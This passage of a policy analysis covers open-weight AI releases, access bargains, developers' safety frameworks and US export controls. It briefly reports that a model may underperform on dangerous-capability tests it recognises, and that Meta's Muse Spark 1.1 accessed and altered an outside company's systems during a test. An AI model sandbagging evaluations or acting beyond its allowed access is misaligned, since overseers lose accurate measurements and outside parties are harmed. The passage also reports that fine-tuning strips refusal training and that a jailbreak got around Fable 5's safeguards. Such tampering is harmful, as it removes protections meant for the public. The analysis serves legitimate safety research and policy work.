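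Four people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the group without AI. The AI group also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

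So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Pooling all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have lowered a novice's chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them.

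The result is good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most novices into competent virologists. We can't conclude the same about current models, which are more capable, or about users who are better at getting help from models. The participants used models without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, but nobody had retrained those models for biology as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Hong and colleagues caution against reading their result as a worst case.

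Novices gained far more on computer tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models often did better on their own, so the novices weren't getting all the help the models could give. A threshold based on computer tasks could thus require developers to restrict releases long before one based on laboratory work would.

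*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that no single test of biological risk can yet serve as the main indicator for a threshold, but that a simulated network attack can for cyber risk. It also says that a model may underperform on a test of dangerous capabilities if it recognises the test. To set a biological threshold, developers would probably have to combine several tests and decide in advance what to do if the results conflicted.

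### Safeguards after release

Developers might be able to publish even very capable models safely if safeguards kept working after someone downloaded the weights, but refusal training does not last. In OpenAI's test, further training brought refusals close to zero while preserving the model's general abilities. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open models, some with extra defences, against nine kinds of tampering and found that current defences largely failed.

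Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more promising, because an attacker has to teach the model something it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models trained on filtered data withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about biological threats, more than ten times as many as models protected only after their initial training. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

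In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and parts of words from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. For their largest models, filtering slowed the learning of medicine as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing power would have, and it worked better on larger models.

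These results may not carry over to the strongest open models. Beam has more than 70 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that a user supplies in the prompt. When OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets, the model still did about as well in biology as expected from its general ability.

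*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from such mixed results that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers carry it out. Filtering seems to last better when developers remove a whole field of science than when they target a niche topic. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. A developer might therefore solve the biological problem and still have a model too dangerous to publish because of the harm it could do to computer networks.

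Casper and colleagues also point out that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the most a developer can do is make removal expensive. A safeguard that cost a million dollars to remove would stop almost every individual. But it would last only until a team with enough money and skill decided to remove it and publish the altered model for everyone else, a possibility that Tse and colleagues note.

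### A danger threshold and a bargaining threshold

All these experiments measure danger, but a harmless free model can remove the access premium as easily as a dangerous one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best closed model scores 108 on a general index and that this top score rises by 15 points a year. Suppose also that models scoring above 110 are too dangerous to release openly, and that the bargain requires an access premium of at least 8 points. The bargaining threshold therefore stays 8 points below the best closed model's score.

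| Time | Best closed model | Bargaining threshold | Danger threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 108 | 100 | 110 | Bargaining |
| In 8 months | 118 | 110 | 110 | Neither |
| In 16 months | 128 | 120 | 110 | Danger |

Publishing a model that scores 105 today would be safe, but it would cut the premium to 3 points. In 16 months, publishing one that scores 115 would be dangerous, though it would leave a premium of 13 points, more than the bargain needs. Using only the danger threshold would therefore fail to protect the bargain now, and using only the bargaining threshold would eventually permit dangerous releases. The parties could apply whichever threshold is stricter at the time, but they would then withhold some models that no safety test had found dangerous, and would have to justify this by what the agreement achieves.

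A single model can rank differently on danger and usefulness, although the example puts both on one scale. Beam led the open models on the pathogen test but trailed in coding. Help Net Security's *Reflection's Beam trails top open models on coding tests* (2026) reports that it scored 44.4 on one test of software work, almost 30 points behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A government that wanted an AI programmer already had a better free model, so Beam's release did little to reduce what a provider could offer that government. A danger threshold based on pathogen knowledge would still have applied to Beam before any of the other open models.

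Better filtering could separate the two thresholds further. If a developer removed dangerous biology knowledge from an otherwise excellent model, it would have a weaker safety reason to withhold the weights, but a ministry that wanted help with software or correspondence would have little reason left to sign an access agreement. A research hospital might still want hosted access to an unfiltered model because the free one lacked the biology it needed. The developer could bargain with that hospital's government while publishing models that were good enough for most other purposes. But it would be offering access to knowledge it considered too dangerous to publish, so it would have to vet the hospital and monitor how the staff used the model.

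## What developers have released, withheld and promised

A release threshold has no effect until developers agree to observe it. The leading American companies already keep their strongest models closed, but a state considering an access bargain also needs to know why. A company may withhold its weights because hosted access earns more, because its own safety policy requires it, or because it has made a binding promise to someone else, such as a government that could fine it for breaking the promise. Only a binding promise gives anyone outside the company a say in the decision. The company can reverse a commercial choice whenever its prospects change, and it can rewrite its own policy, though it may have to explain the change publicly.

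### Meta's changes of course

Meta launched its open-weight Llama models in February 2023. According to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026), the models gave Meta influence over other developers, while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. In *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), Meta described itself as "committed to openly accessible AI" and said it wanted open access to become the industry standard.

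Meta stopped publishing its models' weights after reorganising its AI work in 2025, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*. On 8 April 2026 it launched a closed flagship model, Muse Spark. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

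Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August. AFP's *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026) reports that the model has 30 billion parameters and that Meta developed it partly from Muse Spark. On the same day, Meta promised to publish the weights of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). On 15 October it published the weights of a version with extra safety training, which Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes as having 816 billion parameters.

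Meta still withholds its strongest model, Muse Wonder. Citing security and performance, its AI chief, Alexandr Wang, said that the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). He was describing Meta's usual practice, so the company could open its next model without contradicting him.

Meta kept Muse Spark 1.2 closed for at least nine weeks before publishing it. If a company at the frontier always published after that long, the permanent offer in the earlier example would be worth about 54 units instead of 100. Meta was some way behind the frontier, so its release did less damage. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which was already free, was better at some tasks. It scored 85 on a programming test and Muse Spark Open scored 76.4, according to Meta's own results as relayed in Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز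 سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026). Meta's model did better on a test of choosing and using software tools.

In his August essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg defends wide access to AI in general terms, arguing against "centralizing superintelligence" and promising free versions that billions of people can use. Meta could keep that promise with a hosted service, without releasing any more model weights. A good free service would also reduce what a state gained from an access bargain, although Meta could later withdraw the service.

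### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

The models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude are all closed, as CNN's *Open vs. closed* explains. OpenAI and Google also release smaller models openly. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Google's Gemma 4 family includes a model with 31 billion parameters. A company can attract programmers with the small model and still charge for the large one.

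OpenAI's safety policy played a part in its release of gpt-oss, since a High rating in the retraining test might have stopped the release. But OpenAI set the threshold for that rating, ran the test and judged the outcome, so no outsider could have held it to a decision not to release the model.

Anthropic's position depends more on a view about safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that he isn't opposed to open-weight models, but doubts that they make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He might therefore approve of publishing some models and not others. Anthropic also sells hosted access, which gives it a commercial reason to keep Claude closed. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would follow Amodei's view or its commercial interest if the two conflicted.

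### Companies that publish their strongest models

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, along with software for running it efficiently. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far, at 2.8 trillion parameters. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Xiaomi also publish strong models. Mistral reports a score of 51 per cent for its Large 4 on a test of finding and repairing software flaws, behind Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56 per cent and a DeepSeek model at 57 per cent.

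On 6 October the French developer Mistral offered Large 4, which has about a trillion parameters, through an API and promised to release the weights later that month. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gave the release date as 27 October. Mistral released the weights on 29 October, after three weeks of further training, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026). That was two days late, though news.at's *Mistral Large 4* counts the promise as kept because the company had undertaken to publish by the end of the month.

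| Date | What the company said | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Meta was committed to openly accessible AI | Stopped publishing weights in 2025, then launched a closed flagship |
| April 2026 | Meta's Muse family would include open models | Published Muse Glimmer four months later |
| August 2026 | Meta would publish Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks | Published it after just over nine weeks |
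| October 2026 | Mistral would publish Large 4 on 27 October | Published it on 29 October |

The companies kept their promises about particular models, roughly on time. Meta's general promise of 2024 proved less reliable, since the company launched a closed flagship model less than 21 months later. An access bargain would need a general promise that covers models not yet built.

An access bargain would also need developers to promise to withhold models, whereas all four of these promises were to publish. A company can quickly keep a promise to publish, and nobody can undo the release afterwards, but it has to keep a promise to withhold through every new model, change of management and rival's release. Mistral's record of keeping its promises is, if anything, discouraging for an access bargain, because the company also says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and "releasing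 them openly".

Mistral's Large 4 changed little for states looking for a free alternative. In Mistral's published results, it scored less than half a point above a DeepSeek model on one programming test and one point above Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on another. In a blind comparison of programming answers, human graders still preferred the closed Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4 in 78 per cent of cases.

Mistral also withholds some things. news.at reports that selected partners, including the security company Orange Cyberdefense, get a specialised version. Anyone who wants to offer Large 4 to others as a service needs a separate commercial licence. A ministry with its own data centre can therefore run the model freely, but one that relies on a local hosting company may depend on Mistral's consent, at least where courts enforce the licence. The earlier Mistral 3 family had the more permissive Apache 2.0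 licence, according to heise online's *Mistral 3*.

### What Meta's safety framework forbids

A company could make its habit of withholding models a rule by writing it into its safety framework, the document that sets out which dangers it tests for and how it responds to them. Meta published such a rule in February 2025, in the first version of its Frontier AI Framework (Meta, 2025). The framework starts with outcomes that Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated attack on a well-defended company network. For each outcome, it describes one or more threat scenarios, or ways an attacker might cause it. It then sorts models by how much they would help an attacker carry out those scenarios.

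| Risk level | Trigger | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned use | Stop development |
| High | The model gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario but does not enable it | Do not release |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release |

Meta's rule for the High risk level covers both hosted and open releases. In practice it could restrict open releases more, because Meta can lower a model's risk level through mitigations and assesses the risk in light of how it plans to release the model. A filter on Meta's servers might bring a hosted model down to Moderate, but someone who downloaded the model could run it without the filter.

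The framework leaves Meta a lot of discretion. It includes only "net new" outcomes, which attackers could not already achieve at the same scale or cost with existing tools. A competitor's open release could therefore remove an outcome from the framework. Meta also concedes that nobody can yet measure uplift definitively, so senior managers make the final assessment. For models below the Critical level, Meta weighs the benefits of release against the risks. Different managers could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test results and still comply with the framework.

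Meta had replaced this framework by April 2026, when it launched Muse Spark under a second version, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. The new version adds loss of control over AI as a danger and changes the trigger for safeguards. A model now needs them if it would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, even if it isn't the only thing that could. This looks stricter, since Meta is no longer automatically excused when a rival's model is equally dangerous. But Meta would still develop or deploy the model once safeguards are "defined, implemented, and validated".

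The second version of Meta's framework also omits a 2025 statement that "we intend to continue to openly release models". The matching passage now lists model weights among the things Meta may share, if its own processes allow. Llama developers who had relied on the original statement had no way to object.

The second version also specifies that the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk may approve a model, demand more tests or require more safeguards. The director is also responsible for updating the framework, which Meta reviews at least once a year. In August Zuckerberg announced that Meta's board would approve the safety criteria and decide whether new models met them. According to Reporter.gr, he wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be solely responsible for such decisions. This could make a rushed release harder, because the managers who want to ship the product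 would no longer make the final decision. But the board is part of Meta, and a foreign government would have no vote on it.

By October the company was using another name, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta said that Muse Spark Open had met its thresholds for release and published results in a document alongside the model. The full evaluation report was to follow "soon". Anyone could therefore download the weights before the full case for their safety was available, and a reader who later found a mistake in it would be too late to prevent the release.

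Meta's first framework lasted at most 14 months. Suppose a state expected a company's promise to withhold weights to last that long on average, after which the company would publish each frontier model as it arrived. The yearly hazard would be about 0.86, and the offer in the worked example would be worth 5.5 units instead of 100. One framework is far too little evidence to establish an average, and a company can revise its policy without publishing anything. Even so, the state would need some reason to expect the promise to last much longer before making a concession worth 50 units.

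### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of Meta's framework, once included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would pause in those circumstances only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor reported the change under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

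The size of Anthropic's lead determines how much a pause can delay more dangerous models. If Anthropic is a year ahead and stops for six months, nobody else builds a more dangerous model in that time. But if a competitor is level with it, the same pause delays such a model very little, and Anthropic loses customers and influence to a company that didn't care enough to stop.

The obvious objection is that the new condition releases Anthropic from its pledge when the pledge would be most useful. Developers are most tempted to cut corners when the race is close and nobody has a significant lead. If two equal companies both adopted the condition, neither would pause, even if each would gladly stop if the other did. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether its lead was large enough, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

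A minimum-participation condition that named the company's competitors would also address this worry, and it would let two companies both stop even if neither had a lead. A condition based on having a lead protects a company from its rivals but gives them no reason to stop too.

The episode is weaker evidence about open weights than it may seem. A developer that pauses gives up its next product, whereas Anthropic can withhold Claude's weights and still sell access to Claude, so it has much less reason to break a promise not to publish. A developer that made its money from open models would face the same problem Anthropic faced with its pause, because it would be giving up its main business while competitors carried on. It might well ask for a similar exception, allowing it to publish whenever a comparable model was already open. With Kimi K3 available, that exception would cover many models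 from the start.

### Why companies publish

A company that publishes its weights gives up some sales of access, so it usually hopes to earn the money elsewhere, perhaps from users who later pay for related services. Kitson reports that Wang expects programmers in China to use Muse Spark Open and wants the United States to remain at the centre of open AI development.

Mistral's selling point is the control it gives customers, who include organisations that want to keep their data on their own machines and adapt the model themselves. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told CNN that companies in regulated industries such as finance are especially keen on open models, which they can use to build their own cyber defences. A hosted service that Mistral could monitor or switch off would be worth less to them.

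A free model also gives customers a reason to rent machines from companies other than the one that paid to train it. Feng, whose newspaper belongs to Alibaba, reported that Alibaba's cloud business had announced that its own chips could run Kimi K3, and that a computing platform built on Huawei's chips had also been adapted to the model.

A free model can also reduce what a rival can charge. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival charges 10 dollars a month for its model, and a company publishes a slightly worse one that costs 2 dollars a month to run. If customers think the rival's better quality is worth 3 dollars, they will pay no more than 5 dollars for it. The publisher earns nothing directly, but it has halved the rival's price, which may be worthwhile if it makes its money from advertising or chips. AFP reports that open models from China spurred American companies to lower their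 prices and build cheaper models. That doesn't prove the Chinese companies published their models for this purpose, since publishing them only to attract users would have had the same effect.

The reasons for keeping models closed are mostly commercial. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google increasingly earn money by controlling access to their most capable models, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. When Meta closed Muse Spark and offered some businesses an early version of its API, *Life After Llama* interpreted this as an attempt to win those companies' customers.

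Commey includes a formula for a private laboratory's choice that helps explain how a company can change sides. The laboratory picks the policy with the highest value of

*profit* − *χ* × *harm*

where *χ* is the share of the harm that the laboratory takes into account, perhaps because it fears lawsuits or cares about the victims. Suppose that publishing would raise its profit by 20 units and cause 50 units of harm, and that *χ* is 0.3. The harm counts for 15, so the laboratory publishes. If its hosted service then grows until publishing would add only 10 to its profit, it withholds the weights. The model is exactly as dangerous as before. A state that saw the company withhold its weights and credited its concern for safety would be surprised when the market turned again.

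Commey's comparison of release policies assumes that a laboratory can commit to whatever it announces. In an access bargain, someone would have to secure that commitment, and what companies would lose by making it would vary greatly. Meta already withholds Muse Wonder, so it might lose little at present by promising to continue. Mistral would be giving up what it sells. News.at reports that it raised 3 billion euros in September at a valuation of more than 21 billion, and its investors would presumably expect compensation on that scale before letting it become a hosting company.

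## United States policy on open models and foreign access

A government that wants an access bargain could try to forbid its companies to publish their strongest models, rather than wait for them to promise restraint. The United States matters most here, since its companies build the leading closed models. Since 2024 it has encouraged open models rather than forbidding them, and has promoted sales of American AI abroad. In June 2026 it also ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two hosted models, and the company switched both models off for everyone for almost three weeks.

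### The 2024 report on open weights

A July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open weights and be ready to act, rather than restrict them immediately. The report's chapter on foreign policy, *Geopolitical Considerations*, weighs what the country might gain and lose abroad.

NTIA argued that countries that can use American models for free may not spend the time and money to build their own. More of the world would then build on American models, which would give the United States more influence over how others use AI. Developing countries might also rely less on models from rival powers. NTIA named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland among the economies that actively supported open models, and saw a chance to strengthen ties with them.

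If NTIA was right, free models could achieve part of the aim of an access bargain, because fewer countries would train their own frontier models. But the countries that chose not to train them would have made no promise, so they could start at any time, and nobody would have the right to inspect their data centres.

However, NTIA warned that foreign armed forces could use American weights without the developer's knowledge. Like CSET, it thought that free models could undercut American chip controls. OpenAI told NTIA that it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers using its hosted models, and that it couldn't have done so if the hackers had downloaded the weights. NTIA noted that these hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available. It concluded that nobody knew how much open models added to the military risk.

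NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models built elsewhere, but that assumption is now out of date, since Chinese companies published the leading open models of late 2026. An American release now gives Chinese developers less that is new to them, which weakens the security objection. The Chinese lead in open models also gives the United States more reason to publish, if the aim is to win back users.

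### A control that gave way to open models

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI diffusion rule. The rule set new limits on chip exports and added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models". Companies would need permission to send such weights to a broad set of countries if training had taken at least 10²⁶ calculations. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, this was roughly double the computing used to train the most advanced models of the time. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes an exception that would let companies based in the United States and certain allied countries send their closed weights anywhere not under an arms embargo.

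The rule didn't apply to published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so the threshold of 10²⁶ training calculations was only a minimum. For example, if power is measured by training computation and somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would need no licence, even though it was well over the threshold.

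Gradient Flow's *Navigating Washington’s New Frontier on AI Controls* gives BIS's likely reasoning, which is that controls on private weights become less effective once an equally capable model is freely available. The argument for restraining open releases starts from the same observation, but BIS responded by loosening controls on the closed model and leaving the open one unrestricted. A developer anywhere in the world could therefore have weakened the American control by publishing a strong enough model.

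The control covered only the weights. A foreign customer could still have used a model through an API while the weights stayed in the United States, so hosted access could still have been part of a bargain.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. That month the Trump administration said it was rescinding the rule, and the official in charge told BIS staff not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The formal rescission came 18 months later, on 19 November 2026, when BIS removed the control on weights from its regulations in a rule about something else, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

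### Free models and exports together

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The official web page, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, predicts that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set the global standards". The plan encouraged open models partly for that reason, in the hope that companies and universities around the world would build on American ones. It let each developer decide whether to release its models openly. A companion executive order promoted exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to models and applications.

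The two policies can support each other commercially, because a country that adopts a free American model may buy American chips to run it. Neither policy requires the customer to limit its own AI in return. A state that can already buy the package has less reason to make a concession to get it.

Promoting American open models does not weaken an access bargain as long as they trail Chinese ones, as Amazon's Ergo trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026. But the policy is meant to draw users away from Chinese models, and the surest way to do that is to publish a better one. In the earlier invented example, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days makes a permanent offer of access worth about 76 units. If an American company published an open model only 60 days behind, the offer would be worth about 49, and a state asked to give up something worth 50 would refuse.

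The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* would push policy further in this direction. The leading laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. The institute proposes that Congress protect only laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. It argues that programmers can't plan around American releases because they have been irregular. It also argues that Chinese models win largely on price because many hosting companies compete to run them.

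A laboratory that accepted this deal would be promising to release models, which is the opposite of promising restraint. It could keep both promises if the scheduled models stayed well behind the frontier. But the institute also wants those models to be strong enough to beat the Chinese alternatives, and it admits that the range of models that are both strong enough and safe enough may be narrow.

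Official support for openness has been uneven. In August 2026 the White House published a national security technology strategy with 15 critical areas. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the 24-page strategy never mentions open weights. The omission may mean little, since the strategy's lists are explicitly incomplete and the White House technology office still had to produce a separate plan for AI.

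### The June directive

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*. The reviews were voluntary, and the order stated that it did not create a licensing system. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic.

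In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that the government had ordered it to suspend use of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by every foreign national, whether abroad or in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was the company's strongest model for cyber work, and Fable 5 was a public version with extra safeguards. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it disabled both models worldwide.

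The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic understood that someone had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic described it, the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws, which the company said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also do. CNN learned that the warning had come from Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor, and outsiders can't tell whether it was right without seeing the government's evidence.

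The government gave access back in steps:

- On 26 June it let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5, in a letter quoted by Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). About 100 American organisations got the model back.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).
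- On 1 July Anthropic began to restore access for everyone else.

The interruption was minor if judged only by its length. If a similar one happened every year, a state would lose about 5 per cent of the benefit, and the offer in the worked example would fall from 100 units to about 95. A state would worry far more about an interruption that never ended or one that came during a crisis. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that other governments learned from the episode to see dependence on American AI as a risk in itself.

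The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this the long-term default. In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now dictating which companies and organisations could use the latest models, which developers had previously decided. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate if officials make requests that companies don't dare refuse.

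An American developer can therefore no longer guarantee access by itself. Anthropic did not choose to withdraw Fable 5, and a promise to a foreign health ministry would not have kept the service running. A credible offer would have to bind the American government as well as the company, or be backed by something the recipient could keep if the government broke the agreement.

### Testing that leaves out open models

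On 4 August officials met the leading AI companies at the White House to discuss the voluntary testing framework that the June order had called for. The officials said the framework would not cover open-weight models, including those from China, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption followed an industry campaign that included an open letter in July. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that the framework would focus on the top American products. The administration had not published the framework, so these details come from anonymous sources.

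Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said around the same time that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI. He also warned that formal regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. The exemption may also have a practical reason, since government testers can download a published Chinese model without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But by then it is too late to withhold the weights.

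In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University agrees that a general ban on open models would be a terrible idea, but sees no reason to exempt them from tests. Version 1.1 of Meta's Muse Spark, a closed model, accessed and altered an outside company's systems during a test. Meta planned to publish the weights of version 1.2. MacCarthy thinks it would be absurd to exempt version 1.2 from the scrutiny version 1.1 would get because Meta decided to publish its weights.

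The usual objection to testing open models is that it is pointless, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. MacCarthy answers that people can sometimes remove the safeguards of closed models too, through fine-tuning or distillation. This only partly answers the objection, because the provider of a closed model can cut off a user who tries. A better answer might be to test what a model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before releasing it.

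MacCarthy also argues that the exemption gives up leverage over China. He would allow a model, open or closed, onto the American market only if its developer complied with American safety rules. This would also be an access bargain, but the United States would be offering access to customers instead of models. It might influence a company that sells hosted services to Americans. A company that earns nothing from its American downloads would lose less from being shut out, though it might still care about its reputation among programmers.

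Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), they agreed to adopt internal controls, audits and outside evaluations. The accord is voluntary, and its four layers of control cover monitoring and auditing, not whether to publish weights. Meta, one of the signatories, published Muse Spark Open 16 days after signing.

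### Attempts to curb Chinese models

Some American officials exempted Chinese open models from testing, while others looked for ways to discourage their use. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would effectively require Americans to get a licence before using their technology. By July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the options included limits on government purchasing and official security warnings, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also raised the possibility of sanctions on companies that had distilled American models. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) found that the government had still not put the open-weight developers on the Entity List over distillation.

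In November Reuters reported that the Treasury and the White House technology office had discussed a milder plan, which would make American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb replied that it uses only a few Chinese models, all of them open-source and run by approved American providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. It was unclear whether the plan would go further.

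Embarrassing Airbnb would do little for an access bargain. Even a complete American ban on Kimi K3 would leave the model available on servers in other countries, and a government in Africa or South America could still use it instead of signing the bargain. Anything that slows development of the next Chinese model would help the bargain.

On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced a new restriction aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. It took effect four days later. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it provides more than 12 million units of processing performance to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, rates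 about 15,800 units, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. By comparison, Moonshot AI reportedly has an agreement with Alibaba to use about 20,000 Nvidia chips.

The rule also makes chips a less dependable offer. A data centre that already owns the chips may need American permission to start renting them to a Chinese company, so the United States would have a say in who could use a recipient's hardware. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need new licences because the government considers diversion more likely there, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved entities. An access bargain would presumably be meant to attract some of these countries.

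### Three policies at once

| Date | Measure | Published weights | Closed models and chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Exempt | Licences for the most advanced closed weights |
| May 2025 | End of enforcement | No control | Control on weights suspended |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan and export order | Encouraged | Exports promoted |
| June 2026 | Directive to Anthropic | Unaffected | Foreign use of two hosted models stopped |
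| August 2026 | Testing framework | Exempt | Voluntary review before release |
| November 2026 | Rule on rented chips | Unaffected | New licences for chips, control on weights formally removed |

The US government thus encourages companies to give some models away, promotes the sale of access to other models, and has shown that it will cut that access off. Free models win users and influence, exports earn money, and being able to suspend access may help if a model turns out to be dangerous. But a state considering an access bargain would see a provider that hopes someone will openly release a good substitute and might stop the service it had agreed to supply.

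Officials could reduce the conflict by stating a threshold, encouraging companies to publish models below it, and offering allies dependable hosted access to models above it. None of the measures in the table sets such a threshold for published weights. The closest was the threshold of 10²⁶ operations for closed weights, which would have risen whenever a sufficiently strong open model appeared.

Graylin and Rosenwasser doubt that access to American models can be kept scarce. They point out that China narrowed the gap with the United States during three years of American chip controls. On OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers switch between models, Chinese open models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures probably overstate the models' popularity, because OpenRouter's users are looking for cheap alternatives.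 Even so, the trend suggests that foreign users have alternatives to American models.

### What the law would let the government stop

American export law treats a developer very differently depending on whether it gives model weights to a particular foreigner, lets a foreigner use a hosted model, or publishes the weights for everyone.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the June directive, concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, because the weights and the model's design together are the working model. The government can control such releases, and the law may treat one as an export to the recipient's home country even if the recipient is in the United States.

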